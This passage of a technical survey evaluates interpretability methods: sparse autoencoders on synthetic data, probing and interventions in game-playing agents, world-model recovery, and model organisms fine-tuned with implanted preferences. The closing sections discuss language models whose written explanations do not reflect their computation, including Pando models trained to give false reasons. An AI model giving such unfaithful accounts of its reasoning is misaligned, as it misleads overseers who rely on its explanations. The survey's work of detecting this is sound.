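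As overlap increased, matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance while their MCC and F1 fell. The other SAEs explained less. A matching pursuit SAE selects each direction to fit what its earlier selections left over, so it can combine overlapping directions into a good fit even when the corresponding features did not fire. On a language model, the better reconstruction would look like progress because MCC and F1 can't be computed without knowing the true features.

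### As many latents as features

The SAEs in the *SynthSAEBench* experiments had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so even a perfect SAE would have missed most of the features. The shortage of latents also favors mixing several features in one latent, because mixing reduces the squared error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the shortage as part of the problem to solve, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

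Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) removed this obstacle in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. They set the SAEs to use 20 latents per sample, about the number of features that fired. Every feature fired at the same rate in one version of the data, while rates in the other ranged from about 1 in 300,000 samples to 1 in 16.

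| SAE type | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, skewed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three unsuccessful types still explained between 67% and 73% of the variance. When firing rates were equal, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the BatchTopK SAE. With 3,200 directions to choose from in 100 dimensions, many different sets of 20 can probably come close to the same activation, so a good fit is weak evidence that the SAE has found the right set.

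When firing rates were skewed, the SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings in this set-up, so an SAE can miss most of the features and still reconstruct the activations fairly well.

The near-perfect result for TopK shows that, with equal firing rates, the data contained enough information to recover the features, so the other types failed because of how they were designed or trained. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit, which keeps exactly 20 latents for every sample, whereas the other types only have to average 20.

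Korznikov and colleagues present this as an easy test and expect correlated features to make recovery harder. The test's features are independent, but their directions overlap heavily. The overlap for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions is about 0.36, by the same measure that gives 0.15 for SynthSAEBench. A real model with thousands of dimensions would have much less overlap unless it had an implausible number of features, so the near-zero recovery rates may be partly due to the small number of dimensions.

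Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench. TopK again did best and Matryoshka did worst, although Matryoshka had led in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison. Korznikov and colleagues measured recovery by each feature's closest match and used different training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK. Both studies found that SAEs can reconstruct activations well while recovering features poorly, but they don't establish which type recovers features best.

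### SAEs with random parts

The true features of real language models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with baselines in which part of the SAE stays at or near its random starting values. They trained the SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One baseline has a frozen random decoder, so it can't learn any directions. Another has a frozen random encoder, so it can't learn which patterns its latents respond to, beyond adjusting their thresholds. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

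They scored these SAEs on standard tests. Sparse probing measures how well a single latent predicts a concept such as a text's language or topic. Causal editing replaces some of a word's latents with another word's. For example, a successful edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 latents active.

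| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also measured interpretability. One language model wrote a description of what activates a latent, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate the latent. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

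Their conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. Across both models and three layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. But a high score alone doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions, since an SAE with random directions reached a probing accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained one.

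The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. That is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions, so these SAEs could have learned approximate features, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any particular feature. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, a direction could reach at most about 0.31 with such a feature, and causal editing still scored 0.68. This stricter version is better evidence that the editing test doesn't require accurate directions.

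In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. They found that the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, and that the SAEs' quality scores were broadly similar. As with the probes on random copies of BERT, an interpretable result is not evidence that the model learned anything.

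### Testing the tests

If standard scores can't reliably distinguish learned features from random ones, the scores need checking. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used known features to check the metrics in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types, at seven sparsity levels, on the SynthSAEBench activations, then adapted three SAEBench metrics to those activations.

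- Sparse probing asks whether a few latents can predict when a feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", is firing.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains probes for four related features, removes the latents that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more that probe suffers than the other three.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on data where two features always occur together, removes the latents most associated with the unwanted feature, and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

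Chanin added three SAEs that should score badly, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled. Chanin also added a "perfect oracle", which had the true directions of the 4,096 most frequent features and always reported their exact activations. A good metric should rank the oracle first and put the trained SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC or F1. The table gives the rank correlations for the trained SAEs, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

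| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracked MCC most closely, but it barely distinguishes good SAEs from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP did not track MCC at all at its usual setting of 10 latents removed. The relationship was stronger on features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, where a good metric should have shown none.

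At SCR's usual setting of 10 latents, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR otherwise looks acceptable at this setting, and a correlation calculated only from trained SAEs would not have revealed the problem. On three other versions of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin considers this range too wide to be sampling noise, but each version had only five trained SAEs, so swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.1.

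Chanin also shuffled the decoder of a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that its latents fired as before but nearly all had the wrong directions. The causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, but the sparse probing and interpretability scores hardly changed, because neither uses the decoder. This helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs did well at probing even though their decoder directions were frozen at random values.

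Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR, whose scores also got worse in some settings as SAEs trained for longer on Gemma. The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, but even it was poor at separating variants of the same SAE type. The synthetic data can't validate the interpretability score, which requires text, or the causal editing test, which requires a language model.

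### If features are not directions

All these synthetic tests assume a form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a feature is a single direction and activations are sums of features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all their features this way, from a weak one, in which they represent some this way. Studies have found evidence for particular linear features, which supports the weak version, but according to the survey, evidence about one feature doesn't justify conclusions about another.

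The months of the year are a common counterexample because researchers have found them arranged in a circle inside language models. The circle doesn't necessarily contradict the hypothesis, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such circles can emerge when a network compresses ordinary linear features that tend to occur together. But the paper also finds signs of features that store a coordinate or a trigonometric value along a direction. These could be an exception, because under the hypothesis a larger value should mean more of the same property.

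*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that if the hypothesis is right, linear features should be able to reconstruct curved structures. It demonstrates this for colours with eight latents from an SAE trained on Gemini embeddings. The latents were picked by exploratory inspection, so the example shows that such a reconstruction is possible but doesn't establish how often it works.

If some features are curved, the scores in these tests become hard to interpret. Suppose a model stores the month as an angle on a circle, and an SAE learns 12 directions, one for each month. The SAE has split one feature into 12 pieces if the true feature is the angle, but it has recovered the features perfectly if each month is a separate feature. Neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.87, so a threshold of 0.8 would also count the direction for January as a match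 for February. Calculating MCC requires a list of true directions, so it can't be used to decide which description is right.

This problem weakens the negative results less than the positive ones. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs missed linear features in data made entirely of linear features, and that result holds whatever real models contain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test because they think an SAE that fails it is unlikely to work on a real model. They also conclude that SAEs are limited by their design and training, not by the linear hypothesis. That holds for the synthetic data, but both could limit SAEs on a language model. A high MCC, or a metric that follows MCC closely, is evidence only about the kinds of features built into the data.

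Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest generating activations under other hypotheses, including curved features, and comparing how SAEs train on these activations and on those of language models. They acknowledge that scoring SAEs on curved features would be difficult. The comparison could still provide some evidence that language models contain curved features, if SAEs behaved on the models as they do on curved synthetic features and not as they do on linear ones.

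## Agents that learned their own internals in a simulated world

An agent that learns by acting in a simulated world gets its internals from training, so nobody decides in advance what each number represents. People do make that decision when they compile a transformer or generate synthetic activations.

### A complete log without labels

The experimenter can still save every activation, and the simulator provides the true state of the world, but neither record shows what the activations represent. For one puzzle-playing agent, the memory alone comes to 18,432 numbers per move, and nothing in the log identifies which of them, if any, represent a box or a route.

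Researchers usually try to relate an agent's learned internals to the simulated world with a probe, which they train and score using the simulator's record. However, a probe can decode information that the agent never uses.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense, the variable they later probed for, could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in new sentences from the network's activations, and it was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data.

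Much of the information about tense came from the networks' word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each word, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started a network with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

A network can also fail to use information it needs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which a language model gave the wrong answer. In one setting, a probe on the model's last layer still picked out the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

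The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image-processing networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations for an object changed the network's count, even though probes could decode little about the count from those layers. In the last layer, probes decoded the count well, but swapping activations had no effect.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how much performance drops, a method that *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), later work has stressed that the removal must be complete but leave unrelated information intact. Otherwise, the network may still use what remains of the property, or its performance may drop because it has lost other information.

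### Plans in a Sokoban-playing agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A probe may be able to read a box's position simply because the agent's input contains it, but the input doesn't contain the agent's plan.

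The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the results of its actions. Its architecture, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three layers. Each layer has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square, and the agent runs through all three layers three times before each move. Agents of this type solve more levels when given extra computation before moving, which suggests planning but could have other causes.

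Bush and colleagues expected a plan to consist of facts about individual squares. For each square they defined two variables: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either variable can also be "never". They labelled the data using what the agent did in the rest of the episode, so the labels may not match the agent's plan at the time if it later changed its plan.

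The experimenters trained linear probes to predict each variable at a square from the 32 numbers in the agent's memory for that square. As a baseline, they trained probes on the raw board, in case a probe could work out the agent's likely route from the board alone. The memory probes did far better. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the baseline a lot but hardly helped the memory probes, so the agent apparently stores what it will do at a square in the memory for that square. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved as it kept computing, as they would if it were refining a plan.

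To test whether the agent acts on these activations, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They then changed the agent's memory at selected squares:

g′ = g + wₖ,

where g is the 32 numbers for the square and wₖ is the probe's weights for the value k. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the longer one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. In some levels the two routes were for the agent and in others for a box, with 200 levels of each kind. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

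| Route changed | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked about 30% of the time in five of the six cases, so disturbing these squares is sometimes enough to send the agent or the box the long way round. Results varied widely between sets of random weights. The evidence is strongest for the box's route in layer 3, where the probe's weights worked about 20 times as often as random ones, and weakest for the same route in layer 1.

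Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. The interventions changed the agent's route through a whole level, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the information the probes decode. But the experimenters reapplied the "never" signal at every step, so we don't know whether an altered plan would persist without repeated intervention.

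The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of selected examples in which the agent appears to drop an unworkable route for a better one. Bush and colleagues also found that the probes became accurate at about the same stage of training as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. Planning would explain this timing, but probe accuracy and the benefit from extra thinking time could also have increased because the agent was getting better at the game.

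In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap by examining the weights of another DRC agent, which had learned on 10 × 10 boards. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for every square. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that mark the paths the agent or a box will take. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

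The weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent can reject a bad plan because obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last steps so that another path can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to change what the agent could do by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4, which should sustain longer paths. The agent then solved a 40 × 40 level.

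Unlike an account of a compiled network, this account can't be checked against an original program. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels. A different account might also pass the same intervention tests, as happened with the XOR networks.

Intervention scores also depend heavily on the test. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves in ordinary levels, interventions using weights from a probe for the agent's movement worked only 20.7% of the time, far less often than in Bush and colleagues' specially designed levels. Changing the agent-movement channels directly worked 53.2% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the agent's choice only when it isn't pushing a box, but their test also included moves when it was pushing one. So a correct label can get a low score if the test includes moments when the agent isn't using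 the variable.

### Board positions in Othello

Unlike a Sokoban agent, which receives the whole board at every step, the network in an earlier line of research never received a board. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, to continue sequences of moves in the board game Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the network was never given the rules. It still produced legal moves reliably, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this could come either from superficial statistics or from keeping track of the board. The moves determine the position exactly, so the experimenters could check a probe's prediction for every square.

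Li and colleagues found that the network represented the board position. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that later researchers used linear probes to read both the position and which discs the latest move had flipped, and found such representations even in networks with a single layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test on seven language models, including Mistral and Llama 2, and reported up to 99% accuracy in linking the models' features to the board without labelled examples.

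An agent that plans by looking ahead needs to represent both the current position and how each possible move would change it. Many researchers use the term "world model" for a representation of the current position alone.

### Recovering a world model from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use "world model" in this more demanding sense, to mean an estimate of the transition probabilities, the chance P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. They prove that an agent's choices contain such a model if the agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, and give an algorithm for extracting it.

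The algorithm takes the agent's policy as input, not its activations. The experimenter can query the policy by giving the agent a state and a goal and observing its first action. The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other.

Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.3, and the experimenter wants to recover this number. The agent gets a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

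- press the left button, then try the door ten times and succeed at most k times;
- press the right button, then try the door ten times and succeed more than k times.

The first button the agent presses shows which outcome its policy favours. With k = 2, the second option has a probability of 0.62, so an ideal agent presses the right button. With k = 3, the first option has a probability of 0.65, so it presses the left one. The algorithm finds the value k* at which the choice switches, then estimates the per-attempt probability as (k* − ½) divided by the number of attempts. With 10 attempts, k* is 3 and the estimate is 2.5/10 = 0.25. With 100 attempts, k* is 30 and the estimate is 0.295.

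Real agents make mistakes, so the guarantee allows for a failure rate δ. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, the error is at most 0.068 for an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101. An agent with δ = 0.9 has the same bound if n = 901, so even an unreliable agent yields an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the first agent's bound is 0.0047, nearly five times that probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the next step need not contain any information about the probabilities.

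They tested a simplified version of the algorithm on a random world with 20 states and five actions. Each agent first learned from random steps in this world, and the algorithm then queried it with goals of different lengths. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to length 10 | Up to 50 | Up to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
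| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The algorithm still recovered the probabilities fairly accurately because the agents did well on average.

However, this test favoured the algorithm. Each agent had an explicit model of the world and answered each query by comparing two probabilities calculated from it, which is the comparison the algorithm assumes. The test is therefore close to parameter recovery with the right model. It doesn't show how well the algorithm would work on a network without an explicit model.

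Richens and colleagues measured error against the true world, so their error figures include both the agent's mistakes and the algorithm's. With 500 steps of experience, longer goals barely reduced the error, which suggests that most of it came from the agent. Comparing the recovered probabilities with the agent's own model would have separated the two sources of error.

The proof also assumes that the agent is competent in the real world. To recover mistaken beliefs, the experimenter has to assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, a weaker version of the assumption in inverse rational control. The algorithm then returns the agent's model, with the same error bound.

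Later work has extended the theorem and found limits to it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves versions for agents that choose partly at random and for worlds the agent can't fully observe. But if goals concern only what the agent observes, and all states look the same to it, its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent isn't competent across the whole set of goals, its choices alone can't identify the true model of the world, because a different model can make the same choices look competent.

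Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows a world model exists in the policy but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. They also object to using interventions to establish that an agent has a world model, because expecting the agent to adapt sensibly when we change its representation of the world may already assume that it has a causal model. This risk is real when someone designs an intervention around the expected answer. But an intervention can fail, as many did in the Sokoban studies, so a success still provides evidence about what the agent uses.

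### Simulated people with written reasons

In many recent social simulations, language models play the people. Each model receives a description of a person, some memories and an account of what is happening, then chooses an action. The log contains all of this text, often with a written explanation of each action. The explanation is easier to read than an activation, but it may not be an accurate label for the internal state that produced the action.

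*What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) explains why a simulation needs to record more than actions. One teenager drafts a post about a bad day, worries that two friends will share it, and deletes it. Another never thinks of posting. A simulation that records only posts can't distinguish them, although a change to the privacy settings might affect only the first.

But a written explanation may not describe what caused the action. Kim and Boggust cite earlier research that found language models can write fluent reasoning that has no causal connection to their answers and omits what influenced those answers. In the simulation, the teenager's age in the prompt might lead the model both to delete the post and to write a plausible story about untrustworthy friends. The log doesn't show whether the explanation influenced the action.

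Kim and Boggust suggest keeping each scenario, explanation and action together, then editing the explanation to see whether the action changes as it should. If the experimenter replaces the untrustworthy friends in the explanation with trusted ones and the model still deletes the post, the stated worry probably wasn't decisive. If the model publishes the post instead, the text can affect the action, but something the explanation doesn't mention may also matter.

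They also distinguish faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects the model's computation, from whether the explanation matches the reasoning of the people the model represents. An explanation could pass either test and fail the other. The match with people's reasoning is also hard to score, because people have only partial access to their own reasons and may give ones that sound acceptable.

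Most simulations have not been tested this way. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable. Some asked a language model to judge. Most studies used a single run, although the same prompt can produce different outputs, and none included the sensitivity analysis needed to show which settings drive the results.

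Larooij and Törnberg ask for operational validity, meaning that a simulation must be accurate in the respects that matter for its purpose. For example, researchers who simulate social media usually want to know how a platform's design affects its users, but they often check only whether the simulated posts resemble real ones. Checking when and how users respond to one another would be more relevant to that purpose.

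Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, want the log to cover the environment in more detail, showing what each agent could see, when it could act, and how its actions changed the world. For instance, an experimenter who puts a news item in every agent's prompt is assuming that everyone has heard the news. Some critics worry that writing out such rules would reduce the language models to narrators of a fixed process. Li and Tao reply that leaving the rules out only hides the same assumptions in prompts and software. Their reply is convincing because an experimenter can't vary an assumption that nobody has written down.

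Li and Tao also ask researchers to change one part of the simulation at a time, include changes that should have no effect, and report how much the results vary across many runs and reworded prompts. The same approach can partly check the reasons an agent writes for its actions. An experimenter can delete one memory, rerun a scene a hundred times to measure how much that memory affects the action, and then check whether the agent's explanations give it the right importance. This tests only the inputs the experimenter varies and doesn't show how the network turns them into a choice.

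## Language models with implanted rules, preferences and quirks

Deleting a memory from a prompt can show that the memory affected a simulated person's choice, but nobody knows beforehand what the full explanation of that choice should be. Researchers do know what a method should find in a model organism, which is a language model they have fine-tuned to follow a particular preference or rule. The method can be as simple as asking the model.

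Such tests involve three values that are easy to confuse. The target value is the one the trainers tried to implant. The learned value is the one the model acts on after training, which researchers estimate from its choices. The reported value is the output of the method being tested. Suppose the trainers want a model to give ceiling height a weight of −40 when it chooses a flat, but its choices after training imply a weight of −10, perhaps because high ceilings are mostly described as desirable in its training text. A method that returns −10 is then correct about the model, and one that returns −40 is wrong even though it matches the target.

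### Asking a model for its own weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured all three quantities. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and the experimenters gave each character five random weights ω between −100 and 100. The character prefers the option with the higher value of

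U = Σᵢ ωᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled to a common range.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and −40 for size, and two condos are otherwise equal. Condo A scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for size, so U = 72 − 32 = 40. Condo B scores 0.5 and 0.1, so U = 40 − 4 = 36, and Macbeth chooses A. If the model has instead learned a weight of −60 for size, A drops to 24 and B to 34, and the model chooses B. Enough such choices reveal the weights the model is using.

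The training data contained 50 choices per character but not the weights themselves. Plunkett and colleagues then had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated the learned weights with logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily it weighed each attribute. The model couldn't see its earlier choices in these conversations, so it couldn't work out its weights from them.

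| Weights compared | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target and learned | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned and reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned and reported by the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned and reported, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports are an important control for the possibility that a fine-tuned model guessed part of its learned weights from common-sense preferences it had kept. The original models had the same common sense, and their guesses were almost useless. The correlations of about 0.5 probably slightly understate the accuracy of the fine-tuned models' reports, because the learned weights were estimated from 50 choices.

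To train the models in self-report, the experimenters showed each one the correct weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They treated the target weights as correct, although the learned weights would have described the model better. The learned weights probably deviate from the targets toward common sense, so a model trained on them could have improved its score just by relying more on common sense in its reports.

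Self-reports also became more accurate for 100 new characters with no implanted preferences. The correlation between the weights the models reported and those behind their choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because general knowledge of what people like could produce both the choices and the reports, and the training may have taught the models to express that knowledge as weights. Reports from a different model with similar general knowledge would help distinguish self-knowledge from general knowledge.

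Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on choices may also have taught the models to state matching weights without relying on whatever produces the choices.

### Whether a correct report has the right cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) examined that possibility using Qwen3, a family of models with public weights. They call a report faithful if it matches the model's choices, and grounded if it comes from the process that produces those choices. They count a report as introspection only if it is both.

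They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen network, only on the characters' choices. Unlike the GPT-4o models in the last row of the table above, these models had no training in self-report. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to make good choices before it could describe them.

| Point in training | Correlation of target and learned weights | Correlation of learned and reported weights |
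|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Self-report would appear not to work if tested at the earlier checkpoint and to work very well if tested at the later one, although the model's choices improved only modestly in between. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well but never reported their new preferences accurately. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the reports correlated negatively with the choices, and Atkinson and colleagues can't yet explain why.

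The delay doesn't always occur. It largely disappeared in one run where the 32-billion-parameter model could reason in writing before it answered. In Google's Gemma 4 family, only the 31-billion-parameter model gave accurate reports, and its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor.

The experimenters removed the adapter's layers in sequence to find out what had changed inside Qwen3. The later checkpoint responded to the removals five or six layers earlier than the first, so the preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the layers that put things into words to use it.

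The experimenters tested this idea on a 40-layer model that had not learned to report its preferences. Training only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more accurate than training all 40. Training only the later layers didn't help. This is good evidence that where a model stores its preferences affects how accurately it reports them, because the experimenters controlled which layers could store them.

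Their test for grounding compares the parts of an adapter that matter for choosing with those that matter for reporting. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. In each pair, one adapter was added to the early checkpoint and gave inaccurate reports, while the other was added to the later checkpoint and gave accurate ones. For each adapter, they estimated how much every component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

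They also switched on only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Adapters with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect, which supports the idea that their choices and reports depend on the same weights.

The similarity score can't reliably classify a single model, because the two groups' scores overlap. One group also uses a checkpoint with more training, which could itself make the two tasks share more weights. Comparing 100 characters within the early checkpoint avoids this problem. Characters with higher similarity did get more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.38). Atkinson and colleagues call this "a sign of life", which seems right. They also point out that an adapter with accurate reports and low similarity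 might be correct for reasons unconnected to how it chooses.

### Pando's car buyers

The characters' weights were hard to guess, but nobody had trained the models to hide them. A method that inspects a network's internals is most useful when the network's account of itself is missing or false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which they control how truthful that account is.

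In one of its three scenarios, the model answers whether to buy a car described by ten fields: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price. The other scenarios ask whether to watch a film and whether a request violates a safety policy. A random decision tree of depth 1 to 4 determines the correct answers, and its depth is the number of fields it uses. Because the labels are random, the rules can look odd. For example, a tree of depth 2 might recommend a new car if it costs less than $52,500 and a used car only if it costs more.

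The trainers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 examples of each rule. They did this in three ways:

- Some models learned only the answers.
- Some also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because the car is new and costs less than $52,500".
- Some learned to give the right answer with a false reason taken from another tree, such as "yes, because the car is black and has over 350 horsepower". The false tree has no fields in common with the true one.

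There are 20 models for each combination of depth, scenario and type of explanation, or 20 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 720 in total. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation examples. They tested these models on inputs the models answered correctly, so the learned behaviour matches the target on the test inputs. The models may still compute their answers in a way that doesn't resemble a tree, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

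An investigator made up of two language models then receives a model's answers to ten random inputs, sometimes with extra information from one method, and has to predict that model's answers to 90 more. GPT-5.1 writes a rule that fits the evidence, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to the remaining inputs.

### The elicitation confounder

If someone can discover a model's rule simply by asking, a tool that reads its activations may seem useful only because the investigator didn't ask well. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. They describe it with five quantities: D is the set of questions and answers already seen, V is the model's explanation, W is the tool's output, X is a new input and Y is the model's answer to it. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the listed information, which also always sees X. They prove that

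0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the model's answer for an investigator who already has the earlier answers, the explanation and the new input. A tool can improve the best possible predictions only by adding information about the answer that the investigator doesn't already have.

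The proof starts with a predictor that assigns probability q to the answer "yes". Its best guess is right with probability ½ + |q − ½|. The tool's output can raise accuracy only by changing q, and the average gain can't exceed the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits this average by the amount of information the output carries.

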